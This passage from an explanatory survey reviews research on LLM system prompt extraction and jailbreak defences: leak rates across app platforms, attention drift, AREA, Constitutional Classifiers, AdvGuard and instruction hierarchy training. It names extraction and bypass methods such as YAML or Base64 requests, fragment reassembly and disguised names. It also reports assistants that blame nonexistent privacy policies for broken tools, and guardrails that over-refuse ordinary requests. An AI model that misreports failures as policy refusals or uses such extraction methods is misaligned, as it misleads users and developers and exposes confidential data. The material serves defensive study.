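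Many filters give developers more than a yes or no. In an example from Google Cloud, the block message names the filters involved, such as those for harassment and jailbreaks. An error message in Microsoft's October 2024 documentation gives one of four severity levels for each of four kinds of harm. If the application shows these levels to users, an attacker can see whether rewording a request has lowered its severity, even while the filter still blocks it.

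But honest users also benefit from knowing why an application refused, because they can rephrase a request it misunderstood. A developer can give a broad reason, such as "this may contain private information", without showing scores. When a rule protects a password, even a broad reason confirms a correct guess, so limiting attempts is more useful than rewording the refusal message.

### Broken tools presented as policy refusals

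A fault can also make an assistant refuse a request that no rule prohibits. For example, a campsite guest asks for their booking details, the database is broken and returns nothing, and the assistant replies that privacy rules prevent it from sharing them. The guest gives up, and the developer thinks the confidentiality instruction is working.

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study used 30 routine requests and 12 imitation business tools, such as those for medical records and stock levels. Every tool returned a success code with unusable data: an empty list, a blank field, an unknown error code or a record with only an ID number. Testing the 30 requests with each of these four faults on four models gave 480 conversations, 396 of which produced a usable reply.

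Another model sorted the replies by whether they admitted a technical failure, treated the faulty data as a real result, or blamed a policy that didn't exist. Singh then repeated the experiment with an added general instruction to prioritise privacy and not share confidential information, and got 380 usable replies.

| Model | Admitted a failure | Treated the data as real | Blamed a policy | Blamed a policy, with the privacy instruction |
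|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.2% | 53.8% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 3.1% |
| All | 43.2% | 56.6% | 0.25% | 3.95% |

False policy refusals rose from one reply in 396 to 15 in 380. Singh describes this as a 15.6-fold increase, but one more case in the first round would have halved that figure. The 15 cases also aren't independent. Nine involved the medical-records tool, which had only two requests. These produced at most 32 conversations in the second round, so at least 28% of those conversations ended in a false refusal. The stock and finance tools produced none. The overall rate of 3.95% is therefore a poor guide to the rate in an application that handles only medical records or only stock.

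A more serious gap is that the study tested only broken tools, so it can't show how many of the 15 refusals the fault caused. A model told to protect confidential information might refuse to read out a patient's allergies even when the lookup works. The model's explanation was still misleading, because the tool had returned nothing to withhold.

The 56.6% rate for treating faulty data as real depends on a strict definition. If a tool returns an empty list and the assistant answers "no transactions found", Singh counts that as a fabrication. Many databases return an empty list when they find no match, so an assistant with no other information could reasonably give that answer. Inventing a balance of zero from a blank field is worse, but the study puts both in the same group.

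The sorting looks fairly reliable. A person who couldn't see the model's labels agreed with 29 of 32 of them, including 15 of the 16 false refusals across both rounds. But the four models date from 2024, so newer agents may behave differently, and each request ran only once under each condition.

Singh proposes detecting false refusals by looking for words such as "privacy" or "restricted" in replies given after a tool has returned nothing useful. On the 396 replies from the first round, this rule raised no false alarms, but it missed the only false refusal, which used none of the listed words. A developer can avoid that problem by having the application record every empty or malformed result when it arrives, before the model replies.

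## System prompt leaks in deployed applications

Most of the extraction experiments so far used system prompts that the researchers had written or could look up. Yang and colleagues tested other people's online applications, whose true prompts they couldn't see.

### A count across six platforms

The team took 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent-building sites of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. On each platform, they chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category. A program then sent every application a set of extraction queries from open-source security communities, repeating each query ten times.

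In all, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 88.7%. The paper labels the platforms A to F without naming them.

| Platform | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking applications, of 200 | 178 | 181 | 186 | 162 | 170 | 187 |
| Leak rate | 89.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% | 93.5% |

With samples of 200, each rate could be off by up to about five percentage points, so the gap between D and F is probably real, but the gap between A and B may not be. The total weights every platform equally, whatever its size, so it doesn't estimate the share of all applications that leak. The paper also doesn't report how many different queries each application received, and more queries give an attacker more chances.

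Researchers already knew that such leaks were common. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) reported that most of the applications it tested in OpenAI's store exposed their system prompts. Yang's team calls its study the first large-scale measurement of prompt leaks. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), which covers leaks and six other weaknesses, makes a similar claim. The clearest advance in Yang's study is that it covers six platforms instead of one.

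### What ten matching replies prove

Yang and colleagues asked developers who had given contact details to confirm the leaks. For the other cases, the team looked for the same content in at least seven of the ten replies to a query, and two researchers then had to agree independently that it was a leak. The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,064 cases developers confirmed, so it's unclear how many depend on the second method.

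Matching replies rule out text that the model invents afresh each time, but the model may still be inventing the same text repeatedly. If the garden shop's assistant knows only its name and job, it might answer ten times that its instructions are to be friendly and help with plants. This is more likely when the application allows little randomness in its replies, and the researchers then learn hardly more from ten replies than from one. A developer may also have planted a decoy prompt, which the model would repeat as consistently as the real one.

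Agreement between replies to different queries is better evidence. Zheng and colleagues required this as well as agreement between repeated queries. In one case they compared the result with a prompt that someone had recovered from the software itself, and the similarity was 0.94. A single comparison doesn't show how often the method fails. Some details, such as a working API key, are convincing by themselves because a model is very unlikely to invent them. One developer revoked a key after Yang's team reported it.

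The seven-in-ten rule can also miss real leaks. If a query obtains the true prompt half the time, it has only a 17% chance of doing so in at least seven of ten tries, although an attacker with ten tries would almost certainly get the prompt at least once. The total could therefore be too high or too low. Even if the models had invented the prompts in a quarter of the 1,064 cases, about two thirds of the applications would still have leaked theirs.

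### What the leaked prompts contained

The paper gives percentages of the leaking applications, from which the approximate numbers follow.

| Content | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Task logic | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as tool names and parameters | 5.1% | 54 |
| Content from a knowledge base, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| The developer's personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
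| Access secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
| Sensitive internal instructions | 0.8% | 9 |

The 100% figure for task logic is unsurprising, since a system prompt consists largely of task logic and a reply without any would be hard to recognise as a leak. The access secrets include private service addresses and system identifiers as well as API keys, so fewer than 17 applications may have exposed a usable key. A popular travel planner exposed a key for the mapping service Amap, which its developer had put in the prompt so that the model could plan routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service on the developer's account.

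The internal instructions came mostly from platform A and contained its rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections. An attacker who reads such rules learns what triggers a refusal.

### Instructions not to leak

About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction in the system prompt not to disclose it. To judge how well such instructions work, we would need to know what share of the applications that had one leaked. That depends on how many of the 136 applications that kept their prompts hidden also had one. Nobody outside knows that number, but the possible range for the leak rate is easy to calculate.

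| Share of the 136 with an instruction | Leak rate with an instruction | Leak rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 100% |
| 52% | 89% | 89% |
| None | 100% | 79% |

Instructions make no difference in the second row and appear to make leaks more likely in the third. Even in the first row, where they do best, four in five applications with an instruction leaked. So the survey shows that an instruction is poor protection against these queries, but it can't show whether having one helps.

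Even the full figures would be inconclusive, because developers with unusually valuable prompts may be more likely to add instructions. The 6% reduction that Zheng and colleagues measured is better evidence, because a controlled test on the same prompts avoids this problem.

### What platforms and developers did

All six platforms acknowledged the reports from Yang and colleagues. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while the others gave no rating. The paper cites OpenAI's bug bounty policy, which excludes model safety problems because they aren't separate bugs that the company can fix directly. When the paper was written, the team was still waiting to hear what the platforms had done about the leaks.

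The team also wrote to 368 developers. Many of those who replied were surprised that a user could obtain the system prompt. Some, including the travel planner's developer, removed personal details or revoked exposed keys.

### The EmailGPT record

The paper cites CVE-2024-5184, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as evidence that leaks lead to further harm. The entry concerns EmailGPT, a browser extension and online service that uses OpenAI's models to help people write emails in Gmail. According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), an attacker could use prompt injection to take over the service's logic and make it leak its system prompts, carry out unwanted prompts, or both.

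The record lists both the leak and the unwanted prompts as results of the same flaw. It doesn't describe the leak as leading to anything else, so it only weakly supports the idea that a leaked prompt causes later harm. *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory* (Alshehri, 2024), the finder's own account, lists loss of intellectual property, denial of service and financial loss. The financial loss would come from an attacker sending repeated requests at the service owner's expense, which doesn't require knowing the system prompt.

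The record rates the severity at 6.5 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the standard scoring system, where the score reflects only a loss of confidentiality, and at 8.5 under version 4.0, where it also reflects effects on other systems. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 9.1. The day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. The developers never answered Alshehri's three messages, and the advisory recommended taking the software off networks immediately.

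Yang and colleagues also cite a flaw in the coding agent Windsurf, which comes closer to showing how a prompt leak can lead to further harm. They report that attackers could use leaked prompt logic to misuse a web-reading tool and steal configuration files. But they describe the tool as insufficiently protected, so better protection might prevent such theft even after a leak.

### How attention drifts

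Yang and colleagues use the term "attention drift" for the shift of attention from the confidentiality instruction to the attacker's question. The drift happens partly because the softmax assigns almost no attention to tokens with clearly negative scores, so most of the attention goes to the few tokens that match well.

In this invented example, the instruction and the question have three tokens each, and the model ignores everything else.

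| Point in the reply | Instruction's scores | Question's scores | Attention to instruction | Attention to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1, −3, −3 | 1, 1, −3 | 34% | 66% |
| A few tokens later | 1, −3, −3 | 2, 2, −3 | 16% | 84% |

For the first token, the instruction's share is

$$\frac{e^{1}+2e^{-3}}{(e^{1}+2e^{-3})+(2e^{1}+e^{-3})} = \frac{2.82}{2.82+5.49} = 34\%$$

The question has the larger share at first because two of its tokens match well, compared with one of the instruction's. When the scores of those two tokens rise by 1, the instruction's share falls by more than half, although its own scores haven't changed.

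To look for this pattern, the team combined ten system prompts, 100 confidentiality instructions and 200 extraction queries on each of three small open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They divided the average attention per instruction token by the sum of the instruction and question averages. This share tended to be lower in successful attacks than in failed ones, even at the first token of the reply. The model's internal representations of the instruction and the question had similar magnitudes, and a clear gap first appeared in the matching scores.

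The paper's own formula for the size of the effect is

$$\frac{P_{\text{question}}}{P_{\text{instruction}}} \approx \frac{n_q\,\rho_q}{n_i\,\rho_i}\;e^{\mu_q-\mu_i}$$

where $P$ is the total attention, $n$ the number of tokens, $\rho$ the share of tokens with a score of zero or more, and $\mu$ the average of those scores. In successful attacks on Llama 2, $\rho$ was 1.54% for the question and 1.39% for the instruction, and $\mu$ was 0.335 and 0.242. If the two texts are equally long, the ratio is about 1.2, which means the question gets 55% of the attention and the instruction 45%. For Mistral, the split is 62% to 38%.

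These leads are modest, but the paper's illustrated example of a successful attack looks far more one-sided. A few tokens with very high scores could explain the difference, because they barely show up in an average and the exponential enlarges them most. The formula also assumes that tokens with negative scores contribute almost nothing. On Llama 2 these tokens outnumber the others by more than 60 to one, so the assumption holds only if their scores are very low.

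### Whether drift causes the leak

Most of the evidence is a correlation between attention and success. The main measurements come from the model's last layer, but earlier layers may already have determined whether the model will comply, in which case the drift would be an effect of that process rather than the cause of compliance.

An experiment with the team's own defence, AREA, gives some causal evidence that attention to the instruction contributes to protection. AREA trains the model's input to draw attention to the instruction and to produce a refusal. When the researchers left out the attention training, protection got worse, and the model sometimes began to refuse and then complied. However, leaving out the refusal training weakened protection slightly more, and the attention training may also change other things inside the model.

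A cleaner test would change only the attention from the reply tokens to the instruction and check whether the leak stops. Epifantsev and colleagues similarly disabled particular attention heads in their multiple-choice study. Until someone runs such a test, attention drift is only a plausible contributing cause in three small models.

### Seven defences on LeakBench

Yang and colleagues built the LeakBench benchmark to measure how well defences prevent system prompt leaks and how much they harm responses to ordinary requests. It contains 50 system prompts from public collections, 200 extraction queries for each of the same three models, and about 100 ordinary requests per system prompt. GPT-4.1 rated how much of the prompt each attack recovered and how useful the replies to ordinary requests were, both on a scale of 1 to 10.

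Four of the seven existing defences add text to the system prompt: rare words scattered around it, a long meaningless prefix, a decoy prompt, or a limit on how much the model may quote. A fifth, PromptKeeper, calculates how probable each reply is under the model and regenerates the reply if that probability looks unlike an ordinary reply's.

PromptObfuscation and SysVec remove the readable prompt. PromptObfuscation replaces it with a soft prompt, a set of trained vectors that take the place of tokens but don't correspond to words. SysVec instead adds trained vectors inside the model's layers. The team also tested a plain confidentiality instruction and AREA on the same benchmark, and the table includes both.

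| Defence | Llama 2 7B, leakage | Llama 2 7B, usefulness | Llama 3.1 8B, leakage | Llama 3.1 8B, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 4.73 | 7.29 | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| Rare words | 5.37 | 7.24 | 6.02 | 7.13 |
| Meaningless prefix | 5.66 | 7.40 | 5.63 | 7.42 |
| Decoy prompt | 5.51 | 7.11 | 6.20 | 7.21 |
| Quotation limit | 6.08 | 7.63 | 7.09 | 7.59 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 | 3.99 | 5.85 | 5.57 |
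| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 | 4.34 | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.08 | 3.98 | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.57 | 6.53 | 1.40 | 7.13 |

On Llama 2, all four text additions led to more leakage than a plain instruction. On Llama 3.1, three of them scored within about half a point of the plain instruction, and the quotation limit did worse. The comparison doesn't include scores for prompts with no defense, so it can't show how much any of these measures reduces leakage.

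PromptKeeper worked much better on Llama 2 than on Llama 3.1 and made both models' replies less useful. It relies on ordinary replies being about equally probable, but the probability of replies to open-ended requests varies a lot, so it flags many harmless replies. PromptObfuscation and SysVec nearly eliminated leakage, with scores close to 1, the lowest possible. Their replies were less useful because, according to the team, a trained substitute learns only the behaviour covered by its training examples.

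DataSentinel, a detector built for prompt injection, caught only 38.3% of LeakBench's extraction queries. Many of these queries look like ordinary questions about earlier text and don't tell the model to abandon its task.

### How AREA works and what it costs

AREA keeps the readable system prompt and its confidentiality instruction. After the instruction, it adds a soft prompt that takes up eight token positions. Training changes only this soft prompt, leaving the model's weights alone, and tries to minimise

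$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{usability}}$$

The first term gets smaller as the first token of the reply attends more to the instruction and less to the user's message. The second gets smaller as the model becomes more likely to answer extraction queries with a fixed refusal sentence. The third is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that keeps replies to ordinary questions close to what the model would write without the defence. The training data contained only 200 general questions and 20 extraction queries.

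AREA leaked slightly more than PromptObfuscation and SysVec, but its replies were much more useful. Its average score across the study's two usability measures was 33% to 45% higher than either of theirs, depending on the model. Training AREA took about nine minutes per system prompt on one Nvidia H200 processor, compared with 31 to 39 minutes for PromptObfuscation and 12 to 30 for SysVec.

Nine minutes of training is short for one application, but a platform with 100,000 applications would need 15,000 processor-hours, and probably more whenever developers edited their prompts. Training also requires access to the model's internals, which the platform has but a developer who rents a closed model through an API doesn't.

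The team also tried the defence in three working agents. The software didn't accept soft prompts, so the team converted them into ordinary tokens. All three agents worked about as well with AREA as with no defence, but PromptObfuscation damaged the one with the longest list of rules.

### Attackers who know about AREA

The researchers wrote queries aimed at weak points in the AREA defence, using tactics such as long harmless introductions and requests for encoded text. On Llama 3.1, leakage scores ranged from 6.1 to 7.5 without a defence and from 1.0 to 1.3 with AREA. With AREA, requests for Base64, Morse and similar encodings leaked the least, scoring 1.0.

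An automated attacker that tried five new queries per round, improving them using earlier replies, did better. After 90 rounds, the best result, which the team picked by comparing it with the true prompt, had a similarity in meaning of about 0.67. A plain instruction averaged 0.68 on LeakBench, so AREA had lost most of its advantage by this measure. The replies were mainly paraphrases and summaries, which would still be useful to someone copying an application's logic.

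A real attacker would already need the prompt to pick replies this way, so 0.67 is an upper limit for that search. Giving usability less weight in training restored some of the protection. Yang and colleagues describe AREA as a mitigation with no absolute guarantee, which fits these results.

### How much a leak matters

Whether a platform should spend nine minutes per prompt depends on how much harm a leak would do. Yang's team emphasises the loss of intellectual property. Others emphasise reconnaissance, where an attacker uses the leaked prompt to plan another attack. Zheng and colleagues describe a prompt that allows detailed answers in an educational context. An attacker who reads it learns to claim that context.

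Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, propose measuring this benefit directly:

$$\text{utility} = \text{ASR}_{\text{with extracted prompt}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without it}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate of a later attack, such as a prompt injection. If an injection works 20% of the time when the attacker lacks the system prompt and 50% when the attacker has it, the leak raises ASR by 30 percentage points. If both figures are 50%, the leak doesn't help that attack. In a preliminary test, the same team found that an earlier extraction method did worse against long, structured prompts and against agents that showed users only their final output. High leak rates for simple chat assistants may therefore not apply to complex agents.

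OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret, but it acknowledges that leaks can help attackers. In one of its scenarios, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids running code, then uses prompt injection to get past the ban and run code remotely. OWASP attributes such losses to developers relying on the prompt for security rather than to the leak itself.

Both sides agree that API keys don't belong in the prompt. They disagree about leaks that exposed task logic but no access secrets, which were the great majority. The survey counted the applications that exposed their logic, but not how many of them were later copied or attacked. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity scores don't measure how useful a leaked prompt is to an attacker.

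### Companies that publish their prompts

Some companies disclose system prompts voluntarily. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic has published prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024. xAI began publishing Grok's after two incidents in which someone changed the prompt without authorisation. The institute found no such disclosure for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba as of November 2025. It cites the EU's code of practice for AI, which asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, though that isn't the same as publishing it.

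Published prompts can be incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison notes that the published text omits the descriptions of Claude's tools, but that Claude listed them when he asked.

In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reports asking Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 about a conversation-ending tool that the published system prompt didn't mention. The model described detailed rules and attributed them to an unpublished part of its context. A model's account of its own context can be wrong, but Anthropic confirms that unpublished versions of the prompt exist.

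Anthropic's choice is some evidence that a company can disclose much of a prompt without ruining its product. But a competitor who copies Claude's prompt doesn't get the model, while someone who copies a small developer's prompt on the GPT Store can run it on the same model. Publication also lets outsiders see when a company changes its rules. Willison found that the new prompt for Fable 5.1 has a rule that Claude must not reproduce song lyrics and, after one refusal, must keep refusing reworded requests for them. Anyone looking for a way around the rule can read what it covers, including its exception for lyrics first published before 1929.

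## Defences that do not depend on wording

The most dependable defence against reframing is to keep out of the model's context any text that would do harm if a customer extracted it. This defence doesn't require the model to refuse or a check to detect what the model has written. It puts the application in much the same position as one whose system prompt has already been published, where the company loses nothing when a customer extracts the prompt.

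### Taking the discount word away from the model

The garden shop's assistant needs three changes. Its developers should remove credentials, such as passwords and keys, from the context. Ordinary code should make every decision about who may do what, instead of the model. Each tool should have only the access its job requires, which security engineers call least privilege.

| | First design | Redesign |
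|---|---|---|
| Discount word | In the system prompt | In the shop's database |
| Decision to give the discount | The model makes it | The checkout code makes it |
| Key for the courier's service | In the system prompt | In the server program that looks up parcels |
| Order lookup | Any order number the model supplies | Only the logged-in customer's orders |
| Tool errors | Full text goes into the context | A short code goes into the context, and the details go into a log |

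Suppose a customer now types "marigold" into the chat.

1. The model passes the word to a discount tool.
2. The tool's code compares it with the word in the database.
3. If they match, the code takes ten per cent off the basket. If they don't, it counts a wrong guess, and after five it stops accepting guesses from that customer.
4. The model receives only "accepted" or "not accepted" and passes this on.

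The correct discount word enters the context only when a customer who already knows it types it. Someone who doesn't know it can ask for the instructions in Welsh, as YAML or as a scene between two shopkeepers, but the model doesn't have the word to reveal. It may invent one, but the checkout will reject it.

Customers can still guess the word. If they know it is one of 500 flower names, five guesses give a 1% chance of success, and someone with 100 accounts can try the whole list. A random code for each customer solves this, and customers don't have to remember it if the shop emails it to them.

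The order lookup takes the customer's identity from the website login, which the model can't change. Someone who claims to be the shop's owner therefore gets no extra access, and neither does a stranger who hides an instruction in a product review. The stranger could still make the assistant misuse the access it has, for example by cancelling the customer's own order. Read-only access or a confirmation button outside the chat would prevent that.

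The instructions on tone and returns stay in the context, so a customer can still extract them. An application that answers questions from documents has to show those documents to the model, although its code can first remove any the user isn't allowed to read. The redesign also doesn't prevent jailbreaks that seek harmful content. These cases need defences that judge text, and such defences make mistakes.

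### Putting text into a standard form

Normalisation converts text to a standard form before a check inspects it. Removing the separators from LANTERN was a simple case. A fuller version also replaces unusual letter variants with ordinary ones, deletes invisible characters, turns look-alike digits back into letters and decodes anything that resembles Base64.

The order of these steps matters. The campsite's rule finds LANTERN in "L4NTERN" only if it turns 4 into A before it deletes everything except letters. Base64 distinguishes capitals from lowercase letters, so converting a message to lowercase ruins any Base64 in it. It is safer to keep the original and search several converted copies. With four conversions, applied once or twice in any order, the check has to search

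$$1 + 4 + 4^2 = 21$$

copies. That is cheap for a string search and expensive for a classifier model. Every extra copy is also another chance of a false alarm, like the one about tern walks.

Normalisation reverses only the changes that the developer anticipated. Translating every message into English is also normalisation, but it didn't help the guardrail that missed Swahili requests. To catch descriptions and paraphrases, a developer needs a check that responds to meaning, usually a classifier.

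### Classifiers as guardrails

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced with NVIDIA, calls a guardrail "a tax on every request" because it adds delay and cost even when no one is attacking. An input check can run while the main model starts work, but the reply may have to wait for an output check to finish.

The comparison covers 7,232 prompts and includes NVIDIA's own guardrails. Some models caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more safe ones. The comparison tested only prompts, so it doesn't show how well the models would catch a leak in a reply to an innocent-looking question.

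A classifier can have the same gaps as refusal training if its training examples are all plain English requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to avoid this.

1. People write a "constitution", which lists permitted and restricted content in plain language. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
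2. A language model without refusal training writes requests and replies for each category.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them, adding known jailbreak techniques and combining these changes.
4. One classifier learns to judge the user's input. Another judges the reply token by token and can stop it partway through.

The input classifier is also trained to block messages that set up a code between the user and the model. This addresses the weakness that Glukhov and colleagues relied on in their proof, where they assumed a filter that checks only the reply.

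The team tested the classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and text changes left out of the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of them on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. This is good evidence that training on many forms of a request helps with new forms, but the figure pools all the techniques, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers would handle requests in Yoruba, for instance.

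The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic says this increase was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable in questions about chemistry.

Anthropic also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. No submission got the prototype to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it too strict to deploy. The human testing was therefore done on a different system from the one that showed only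 a small increase in refusals.

### Judging a reply together with its request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses found in further testing. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and have the model reassemble them, or have the model use innocent names for dangerous things so that the reply looked harmless by itself. Both techniques made the model somewhat less capable. On a set of hard science questions, two attacks that combined fragments with disguised replies cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

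The team replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. Then they made it cheaper by running a small classifier on everything and passing only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a calculation on the activations the model has already produced:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

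Here $\mathbf{x}$ holds the activations, and training chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 for harmful exchanges. Like the refusal score, the probe's score is a projection onto a direction. But a high value here triggers an outside check, so it still has an effect when the model has detected harm and failed to refuse. For the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe sends to the larger classifier, the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and then applies $\sigma$. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −0.5, the average is 0.875 and $p$ is about 0.71.

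The probe runs throughout the reply. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal in some jailbreaks returned while the model was writing, so the probe might catch role-play attacks that look harmless at the start. This is an inference, because the two teams used different models and attacks. The probe could also miss harmful requests in low-resource languages, where Aziz and colleagues found a weak harm signal.

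Testers had eight questions about weapons. The team counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Computing cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100% |
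| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in cost is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have expected 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Testers also found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing the final system.

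Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but the 0.38% came from a different set-up. In their own comparison, the rate fell only from 0.073% to 0.05%, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported an automated technique that works against "the best defended systems".

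These classifiers detect information about weapons, so they would not block the garden shop's discount word. A developer could write a constitution for confidential business text and train a small classifier on it, but the probe requires access to the model's activations.

### Detecting extraction across several queries

A guest using a campsite's assistant might ask what guidelines it follows, then how it would phrase one of them, then for the exact wording. Each question is ordinary, so a guardrail that checks one message at a time may pass them all. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which also checks for patterns across a session.

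1. A small classifier scores each query and blocks it if the score is above 0.8.
2. Software turns each remaining query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and links it to the most similar earlier query if the similarity is high enough.
3. Linked queries form a group. The software adds up the similarities in each group and uses a statistical test to pick out unusually large totals.
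4. A second classifier examines how the links in that group are arranged, because someone who is patiently editing an essay also sends many similar messages. If it classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

AdvGuard doesn't need the system prompt, the replies or the model's internals, so it can protect an application built on a closed model. It added 33 milliseconds per query on average.

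Two attack programs that adapt to a model's replies, one of them PLeak, recovered 73% to 95% of the system prompts exactly from four undefended models. With AdvGuard in front of the models, they recovered 0% to 1%. The similarity in meaning between the extracted text and the system prompt fell from 0.81–0.99 to 0.02–0.25, so AdvGuard stopped most paraphrased leaks as well. PromptKeeper did about as well in this test, but it needs access to the generation process.

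In tests that mixed attacks with harmless queries, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attacks. It usually flagged under 1% of harmless single questions, but in the main tests with real conversations it flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of harmless queries. A false alarm during a conversation can make the user lose the rest of the session.

Some of the paper's combined scores don't fit its stated mix of one attack to nine harmless queries. F1 combines recall, the share of attacks caught, with precision, the share of flagged queries that are attacks:

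$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With near-perfect recall and a 3.4% false-alarm rate, that mix gives an F1 of about 87%, but the paper reports 98% for one such case. The separate recall and false-alarm rates are safer to use than the F1.

AdvGuard starts analysing queries as a group only after 30 related queries. Until then, it relies on its first classifier, which caught 69% of attack queries when the team tested it alone on conversations. In the Keysight study, a single request for YAML obtained something from most of the prompts, so many attackers would finish before the group analysis began. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts, a case the AdvGuard study excludes. That study used only English prompts and four small or old models, including GPT-2. AdvGuard seems most useful against programs that send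 hundreds of variations, and much less useful against a person who can succeed with one well-chosen request.

### Training the model to rank instructions

Besides adding guardrails, which leave the model unchanged, companies can change the model so that its refusals depend less on how a request is phrased. Multilingual training, for example, makes refusals depend less on the language of the request.

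A model's context may contain safety rules in a system message, guidance from a developer, a request from a user and text from a web page, with no built-in priority among them. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training a model on conflicts between such sources and rewarding it for following the more trusted one.

Training GPT-5 Mini on IH-Challenge, OpenAI's dataset for this, raised the model's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1% and reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. An earlier version of the method improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against prompt extraction by 63%, but the model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

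Ranking instructions helps only if the model recognises that they conflict, and it can easily miss a conflict when a user asks for the assistant's settings in YAML. Explicit rules in the system prompt can make the conflict easier to recognise, and AREA is designed to keep the model's attention on the instruction. But all of these defences still depend on learned behaviour. In Shida and colleagues' experiment, combined techniques still got past gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to rank instructions.

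### Reasoning about a policy before answering

A model that reasons before answering can work out that the YAML file would contain "marigold". OpenAI has trained models to reason about its safety policies in this way. Some guardrails also reason, including gpt-oss-safeguard, one of the models in the Artificial Analysis comparison. It takes a developer's written policy and reasons about whether a message breaks it, so a shop could supply its own rule about discount words without training a classifier.

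It is less clear how much the reasoning adds. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) used four general models as guardrails, once with a detailed policy and once with an added instruction to reason step by step. The table shows the average F1 over their five collections of attacks and, separately, the F1 for PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

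| Model | Attacks, without → with reasoning | PHTest, without → with reasoning | Seconds per attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.96 → 0.96 | 1.5 → 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.82 | 0.6 → 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.86 | 4.5 → 8.6 |
| Mistral Large | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.88 → 0.83 | 1.6 → 8.7 |

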